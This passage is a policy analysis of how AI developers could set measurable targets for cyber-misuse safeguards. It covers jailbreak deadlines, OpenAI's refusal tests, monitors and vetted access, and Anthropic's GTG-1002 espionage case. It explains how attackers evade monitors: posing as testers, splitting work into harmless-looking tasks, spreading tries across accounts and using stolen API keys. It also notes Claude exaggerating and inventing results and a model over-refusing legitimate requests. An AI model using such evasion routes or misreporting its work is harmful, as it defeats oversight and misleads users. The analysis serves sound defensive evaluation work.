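A developer could use the CJS scale to set a mitigation objective, for example that no finding at CJS-3 or above stays unresolved for more than seven days. Outsiders could check this from a log of reports and fixes. The objective would also cover jailbreaks that testers find privately, unlike Anthropic's forecast about its biology filters, which covered only public ones. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but it sets no deadline for finishing them.

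Such an objective, like a monthly count of jailbreaks, covers only the jailbreaks that somebody notices. It therefore needs a minimum amount of testing alongside it, and outside researchers need a way to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers must provide effective channels for these reports. The clock should start when a report arrives, because if it starts only when the developer confirms the severity, the developer can gain time by disputing the rating.

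The moving baseline creates another loophole. If a rival released an equally capable model, the rating could fall to CJS-0, and the developer could resolve a finding without fixing anything. The rating could also fall because rivals' safeguards are weak, if assessors count jailbroken models as existing tools. FAR.AI spent only about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The objective should therefore use the rating from the date of the report and state which tools count as available.

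US federal agencies long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, to decide how quickly to repair them. According to Resilient Cyber, the cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced that approach because a severity score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. Deadlines for jailbreaks likewise shouldn't depend on severity alone, and should be shorter when there is evidence of use in real attacks.

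The seven days also need a justification, which can come from a threat model. In the ransomware example, the tolerance is $50 million of added harm a year. Suppose the safeguards normally stop 80% of campaigns, which leaves $40 million of added harm, $10 million below the tolerance. A critical jailbreak that lets every campaign through would add about $440,000 of harm a day, so the total would reach the tolerance after about 23 days of exposure a year. If the developer expects four of these jailbreaks a year, exposure from each would have to average less than six days.

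If attackers start using a jailbreak three days before anyone reports it, the developer has less than three days left to fix it, so a seven-day deadline is too slow. If the safeguards normally stopped 90% of campaigns, each jailbreak could stay usable for about 15 days and the developer would still meet its target, so a deadline of seven days from the report would be fast enough.

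## OpenAI's cyber safeguards at the High and Critical levels

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first it classed as Critical. OpenAI tightened access and internal controls between the two releases, but it is less clear whether it also raised the level of performance it required of its safeguards.

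### What each label requires

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. The framework has no safeguard standard for Critical models, and OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had written that standard.

OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. It covers the possible routes to severe harm, the evidence for each safeguard, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

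OpenAI's original rule was closer to a measurable target. Under the beta version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score with safeguards was "medium" or below. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, a practice it called flawed. A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score even if a jailbreak would restore its full capability.

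In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was rewriting the framework by August 2026, but in September it still judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical. *Path to Astra* says that safeguards for such a model must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. Neither requirement includes a rate or a deadline.

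When OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, it paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue. This kept the promise to halt development only if those controls count as the missing standard.

### Refusal training

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk security work, give limited answers about riskier techniques, and refuse harmful actions such as stealing data from other people's systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was treated as High but followed this policy slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking, an older model that was not. It was also more helpful with legitimate requests.

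Refusals improved much more by the time of Astra. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reports how often four recent models refused a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts:

| Model | Cyber label | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | High | 87.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 91.5% |

Refusal scores vary more among the three High models than between Luna and Astra, so a model's level is a poor guide to how well it refuses. Luna's score may also overstate its safeguards, since OpenAI notes that the model tends to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

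The 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, which suggests a test of about 350 prompts. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes the result more convincing than if all the prompts had come from attackers used in training.

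OpenAI ran this test without its production filters. That helps explain why 41% of the prompts got past GPT-5.6 Sol, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for the same model in 1,500 attacks. OpenAI's attackers also wrote their prompts specifically for these models, while FAR.AI used published techniques.

Those refusal rates are for single prompts. To account for persistent attackers, OpenAI also runs a test in which the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. The pass rate at a stated *n* would be a better basis for a mitigation objective than the average over single prompts.

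### The conversation monitor

GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor works in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether they contain harmful actions or high-risk dual-use work. OpenAI published these results:

| Stage | Detection rate | Precision | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, recognising cybersecurity content | Over 90% | Not given | Content resembling live traffic |
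| Reasoning model, on users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | Difficult cases labelled by experts |
| Reasoning model, on the model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | Difficult cases labelled by experts |

OpenAI tuned the first stage to detect at least 90% of cybersecurity content. But that target only concerns the topic of a conversation, so a classifier could meet it by recognising every harmless question about passwords while missing a lot of exploit development.

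The second stage checks only what the first passes on. If the first stage misses 10% of harmful answers and the second detects 88.8% of the rest, the whole system detects about 80%. The corresponding figure for prompts is 70%. Performance on ordinary traffic could be higher, since the difficult cases included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor.

A precision of 24.1% means that about three in four flagged answers were neither harmful nor high-risk. Estimating how often the monitor would flag a defender's legitimate work also requires the share of harmful answers in the test set, which OpenAI doesn't state. If a tenth of the answers were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 31% of the others, compared with about 3% if only a hundredth were harmful. A false-positive rate on live traffic would measure directly how often the monitor flags legitimate work.

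Both detection rates are for single messages, although OpenAI concluded from its threat modelling that cyber risk is best assessed by whole campaign. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers might split a campaign into steps that its policy classes as low-risk, a danger it calls "under-studied".

For Astra, OpenAI kept the two stages and added classifiers, first used with GPT-5.6 Sol, that read the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests a harmful answer, the system holds back the text while another model checks it. OpenAI also now measures and reports the monitor's performance across both stages together, so readers no longer have to multiply the figures for each stage.

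In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, a model below the Critical level. If Astra's safeguards are stronger overall, the improvement comes mostly from other layers.

### How much effort jailbreaks took

Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paid red-teamers to attack the reasoning monitor. In 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests, or one every 229 hours. In another 2,151 hours, testers looked for individual harmful messages that the monitor failed to block, and experts confirmed 132, about one every 16 hours.

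OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks didn't need to delay the release. It reasoned that other layers would still protect the model and that it could fix the jailbreaks later. This may have been the right decision, but OpenAI hadn't published a limit on universal jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how many would have been too many.

AISI tested the model together with its monitor and developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The attack fits in a single message, and within 200 tries it succeeded on 77.8% of the prohibited cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had also noticed that skilled groups among its own testers found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups found none. The 229-hour average is therefore a poor estimate of how long a capable attacker would need.

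AISI's result also shows how much an attacker's measured success rate depends on whether it is counted per try or per request. If every request were equally hard and every try independent, a 77.8% success rate within 200 tries would correspond to about 0.75% per try. A developer could then truthfully claim that its safeguards stop more than 99% of attempts, even though an attacker with 200 tries per request would defeat them on more than three-quarters of requests.

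Those failed tries can still expose the attacker. If each one has a 1% chance of leading to action against the account, an attacker who makes 200 tries from one account has an 87% chance of losing it. Spreading the tries evenly over 20 accounts would reduce the risk to each account to about 10%, unless OpenAI can link them.

Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards, with feedback on which layer had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent, so the result can't show a minimum time needed to evade the safeguards. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has added mitigations. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack, but computing time can't easily be converted into the days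 a criminal would need.

The four organisations' count of zero can't be compared with the earlier count of six either, because OpenAI changed what counts as a universal jailbreak. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a universal jailbreak had to produce prohibited content on six requests. For Astra, testers also check how much of the model's skill remains after the jailbreak, using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine on which Astra scored 100%. The new criterion is closer to measuring harm, since a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it leaves the model unable to write a working exploit. It also brings back part of the beta framework's approach, but the test now includes an attacker.

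### Acting against accounts

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI began keeping a running total of each account's risky cyber activity. Flagged activity goes through automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict their access or ban them. With Astra, it can also move a suspicious account to a stricter refusal policy that rules out most dual-use work, and monitor activity across several conversations.

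This layer matters most for a campaign-level objective, but OpenAI gives no figures for it in either system card's description of enforcement. To assess it, an outsider would need to know what share of malicious accounts OpenAI finds, how long it takes to act, how often it bans innocent users, and how often banned users come back. OpenAI acknowledges that its identity checks may not stop people from returning under new names. It also says that the monitor's false alarms create extra work, which can delay finding real attackers.

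Astra's test results suggest that the review deadline would have to be less than a day. When OpenAI asked Astra to attack a hardened operating system, the model found new flaws and wrote a working exploit within 12 hours. In another test, it took 29 hours to break an incompletely protected browser build and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. A 24-hour review would come too late to stop the first exploit, so the real-time filters would have to stop it or at least delay the work until a reviewer could act.

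The safeguards also cover users unevenly, because companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user but don't have to. Without identifiers, OpenAI may see thousands of people as a single account and be unable to ban one person without cutting off the rest.

### Vetted access

OpenAI launched its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents it as a way to help defenders while strengthening safeguards for everyone. At first, any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cyber functions, and only frequent users of those functions had to verify their identity. An attacker could therefore do some work before having to verify theirs.

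OpenAI checks users before giving them access to Astra's advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers received access first, with a wider tier for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, to follow. Astra will do much more under Daybreak Blue than under standard access. OpenAI found that it completed 2.4% of tasks involving proof-of-concept exploits under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams stage, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that go beyond the tier's purpose.

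Vetting changes the calculation of a safeguard target by removing attackers before they use the model. It also gives attackers two new ways in, since they can fake an identity or steal the account of someone who passed the checks. Suppose that 10,000 defenders and 50 attackers apply for access each year. The checks reject 5% of the defenders and 90% of the attackers, and criminals then steal one in every 1,000 of the defenders' accounts. If the threat model allows 2.5 malicious accounts a year to go unstopped, and all are equally dangerous, monitoring has to do the following:

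| Situation | Malicious accounts a year | Share that monitoring must stop |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 50 | 95% |
| Vetting, no stolen accounts | 5 | 50% |
| Vetting, with stolen accounts | 14.5 | 83% |
| As above, but the checks reject 99% of attackers | 10 | 75% |
| As above, but with 90% rejected and half as many thefts | 9.75 | 74% |

Checks that reject 90% of attackers reduce the number of malicious accounts by only 71%, because an identity check can't detect a thief who uses a real defender's account. Halving account thefts helps about as much as raising the checks' rejection rate from 90% to 99%. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since individuals must turn on its Advanced Account Security to use Daybreak Blue, and its threat model for Astra includes stolen trusted identities.

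Vetting also makes monitoring harder. In the example, suppose the monitor flags 80% of malicious accounts and 1% of legitimate ones. Without vetting, 40 of the 140 flagged accounts would be malicious, or 29%. With vetting and stolen accounts, about 12 of 107 would be, or 11%. The false-positive rate would probably also rise, because much of vetted users' normal work resembles attacks. A better signal in this group may be a change in behaviour, such as a login from a new country followed by work on targets outside the user's approved scope.

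Vetting reduces overall risk less if rejected applicants can get what they need through standard access. Doing so is harder with Astra than it was with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose advanced functions were open to users by default.

### Whether a target changed with the label

Because of Astra's Critical label, OpenAI was more cautious about who could use the model and how its own staff handled it. The company encrypted saved versions of Astra, monitored all of the model's tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before internal use. For customers' use, OpenAI also added a monitor that can stop Astra from taking harmful actions nobody asked for.

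OpenAI applied the same stated test of sufficiency to GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, approving both on the grounds that their safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its public explanations include a minimum rate for recognising cybersecurity content, but no minimum rate for detecting harmful use and no required evasion time or response time. OpenAI keeps the full Safeguards Reports internal because they contain information that could help attackers, so it may have numerical targets that it hasn't published.

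Standard access was already restrictive before any model reached Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, completed 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks without special access, while Astra completed 2.4%. Astra's lower rate doesn't show whether risk fell, because a more capable model can do more harm with each task it completes.

OpenAI's threat model couldn't yet support a specific percentage. For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It asked whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort each would take, for both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. These are the right questions, but the public version leaves out how many groups would attempt such attacks, how much Astra would improve their chances,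 and how much risk OpenAI accepts.

The target could also rise even if the label stayed the same. Suppose that unrestricted access to Astra would raise the yearly chance of releasing a successful worm by two percentage points for each of five groups, and that OpenAI accepts an added risk of 0.5% a year. Safeguards would then have to remove 95% of the added risk.

If the next model gave each group four percentage points instead of two, safeguards would have to remove 97.5% of the added risk, and a system that had just met the old target would have to halve the share it lets through. OpenAI could still label both models Critical, since its framework has no higher level.

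The choice of threats also determines which attacks a target would cover. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex focused on sustained, sophisticated operations, as distinct from ordinary cybercrime such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. Several of SaferAI's nine scenarios describe ordinary cybercrime in this sense. OpenAI's usage policies still prohibit it, but safeguards could be sufficient under the Preparedness Framework even if they left a large amount of it unstopped. A detection target for ransomware would need its own threat model and tolerance, because no single campaign is likely to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

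## An espionage campaign that monitoring caught late

A developer has to find malicious accounts and stop them quickly, and real attacks provide some evidence of how well developers do both. In one early case, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

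### What happened

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, and disclosed the case in November. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

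Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw and exploited it in one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude extracted and sorted a database in two to six hours, with five to 20 minutes of human review. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

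The 80–90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work but does not measure uplift. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations with human staff, but more slowly. To derive a safeguard target from this case, a developer would need to know how many of the intrusions would have failed, or never begun, without the model.

### Doubts about the evidence

Security specialists complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search for the same attackers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists these first among the details missing from Anthropic's report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

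Some critics went further and called the report exaggerated or "made up", according to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database. The article also quotes the security expert Kevin Beaumont, who thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the group used. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on such tools. If Beaumont is right, some victims may have been able to protect themselves, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic acted fast enough.

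Anthropic corrected one error in its shorter account the day after publication, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The listed changes don't include any indicators of compromise. Anthropic did publish network addresses and domain names for many of the cases in its September 2026 report. One of those cases, a Russian espionage operation, used a method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi that Microsoft had described two months earlier.

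Readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of GTG-1002. Its admission that intrusions succeeded is more credible than its estimate of Claude's share of the work, because a company gains little from admitting a failure but may benefit from making its model sound powerful.

### Why detection alone is a poor measure

Anthropic says that the attackers' deception worked for long enough to let them launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. It also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, whose intrusions could continue after the bans. Counting detections per campaign would still give Anthropic's monitoring a perfect score, one out of one, despite the delay and the possible further intrusions.

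Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. It also doesn't say whether any intrusions succeeded during the ten-day investigation. Its two examples suggest that Claude could go from a first scan to a stolen database in three to ten hours of work, plus the time to move through the victim's network. An attack could therefore start and finish well within the ten days.

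Investigators sometimes have a reason to wait before banning an account, because the ban can warn a group before investigators have found its other accounts. A deadline should therefore apply to stopping attacks on victims, and the investigation can take longer.

### An objective based on the stage of the attack

A developer could base its objective on how far an attack has got when staff stop it. For example, it might require staff to stop attacks on at least 70% of targets before the first break-in, and on at least 90% before any data leaves the target's network. It would measure this per target because GTG-1002 attacked many organisations at once, and each attack could be at a different stage.

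The example below compares two monitors. Each faces attacks on 100 targets, and every attack would succeed if nobody intervened. We assume that a break-in without data theft does 20% of the harm of a completed attack.

| When staff stop the attack | Harm already done | Early monitor | Late monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break-in | 0% | 70 targets | 20 targets |
| After the break-in, before data leaves | 20% | 20 targets | 25 targets |
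| After data leaves | 100% | 5 targets | 50 targets |
| Never | 100% | 5 targets | 5 targets |
| **Detection rate** | | **95%** | **95%** |
| **Harm prevented** | | **86%** | **40%** |

If the threat model required a 75% reduction in harm, as in the worked ransomware example, only the early monitor would be good enough.

This objective is harder to apply to a real campaign. If "a handful" means five, GTG-1002 failed to break into 25 of its 30 targets, or 83%. Some of those attacks may have failed because the networks were well defended or because Claude made up a password, so crediting the monitor with all 25 failures could overstate its performance. Staged attacks give a better measure, because testers can check whether each one would have succeeded without the monitor.

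### The logs and staff it would need

To determine what stage an attack has reached, investigators need timestamped records of what the user asked, what the model did with its tools and which systems it contacted. They also need payment or network data that can link accounts, and they must keep the records long enough to reconstruct a campaign that lasts weeks.

Some traffic doesn't leave such records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for life-science researchers that hid its content by using a service with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep users' exchanges. Other attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that give a customer's software access to a model, so their requests appeared under the legitimate customer's name.

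Staffing can cause long delays even when the monitor raises an alarm immediately. A team that works 40 hours a week is on duty only 24% of the time, so a ten-hour attack could start on Friday night and finish long before anyone read the alarm. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time staff.

Reviewing every flag may require many more staff. In the earlier example of a two-stage detector, reviewers received about 190 flags a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, the work would fill about 12 shifts a day and require about 17 full-time staff. The developer could instead pause risky tool use automatically until someone reviews it, but this would also interrupt legitimate security work.

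### How far later attacks got

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show how widely the timing varied:

| Operation | Pace | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Used one stolen API key for about three weeks | Took over a terabyte of data from a technology provider |
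| A French-speaking hacktivist | Ran for a month on stolen API keys | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days | Stole one vendor's API keys, but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
| A commercial surveillance platform | Not stated | Was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account |

Anthropic doesn't say when its systems first flagged each operation, so these durations only approximate detection times. But the hacktivist broke into a third of the targets, so detection came too late for many victims.

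Individual breaches were much faster than the campaigns. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A daily review of flags would usually come too late to stop a breach this fast, but a team that suspended accounts within an hour might stop it if the monitor flagged the first steps.

Monitors have more time to catch influence operations. Anthropic can sometimes see people planning a campaign and creating fake personas before they publish anything, and it says it disrupted several operations before they built an audience. A developer could reasonably set a deadline of days for influence operations and minutes or hours for network intrusions.

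### What threat reports count

Threat reports mostly describe the cases developers found and the accounts they banned. Anthropic says its September cases are the "most notable and novel" ones, so they aren't a full count even of the misuse it detected. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts but doesn't say how many accounts each contained. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024.

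Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how criminals and state-backed groups use AI, and says Google disables malicious accounts on its Gemini models. Such reports help other companies recognise an attacker's methods, but readers can't calculate a detection rate from them without an estimate of how many cases were missed. For example, if OpenAI reported catching 40 networks, its detection rate would be 80% if it had missed ten others, but only 10% if it had missed 360.

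The number of banned accounts is even less informative, because one actor can open many. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans. A developer that bans the same person ten times may report ten times as many bans as one that keeps the person out after the first ban.

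Refusal rates don't solve the problem either. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the work into smaller sessions. The actor still used Claude to build spyware for Windows.

Campaigns that use several companies' models are even harder to count. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in a campaign. Each developer might then see only part of it, and one might detect it while another misses it.

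### Estimating what the monitor missed

Planted test campaigns give the most direct estimate of the detection rate. A developer hires testers to attack networks built for the purpose, without telling the staff on duty. The tests also measure how far each campaign gets. If staff catch 17 of 20 campaigns, the estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. The tests should include stolen API keys and shared accounts, since real attackers use them.

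Random audits of unflagged traffic can find methods that nobody thought to test. Because misuse is rare, auditors should concentrate on groups where it is more likely. Suppose the monitor catches 70 malicious accounts among customers doing security work, and 20,000 accounts in that group remain unflagged. If auditors examine 2,000 of those at random and find three malicious ones, they would estimate that the monitor missed 30 accounts and has a detection rate of 70%. With only three finds, however, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 88, which gives a detection rate between 44% and 92%.

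Even auditors who examine each account's whole history will miss misuse they can't recognise, and the estimate doesn't cover customers outside the group. In a related exercise, Anthropic looked for biological research in 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because Anthropic chose the institutions deliberately, the result can't provide a miss rate for all users.

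Victims' reports supply evidence from outside the developer's monitoring. A company that was broken into can share the time of the attack and the addresses of the affected systems, and the developer can search its logs for them. If this confirms that 40 reported attacks used the developer's model, and the monitor had already flagged 24 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%. If the monitor had found 60 attacks in total, the estimated total number of attacks would be 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and then counting how many in a second catch are marked.

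The calculation assumes that the monitor and the victims find attacks independently, which is unlikely. Attacks that the monitor stops early leave no victims to report them, so the estimated rate may be too low. But careless attackers are easier for both to notice, which raises the estimate. Victims also may not know that an attacker used AI. In one case, Google found an exploit whose style strongly suggested that an AI model had helped write it, though probably not Gemini. If Google shared the code with other developers, they could search their own logs for it.

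Tips from outsiders already reveal some cases that monitoring missed. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report this way, one from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and the other from OpenAI. These cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because Anthropic selected them and nobody knows how many others went unreported. But a developer that recorded how it first learned of every case, including those it didn't publish, could compare the cases its monitor found with those outsiders found.
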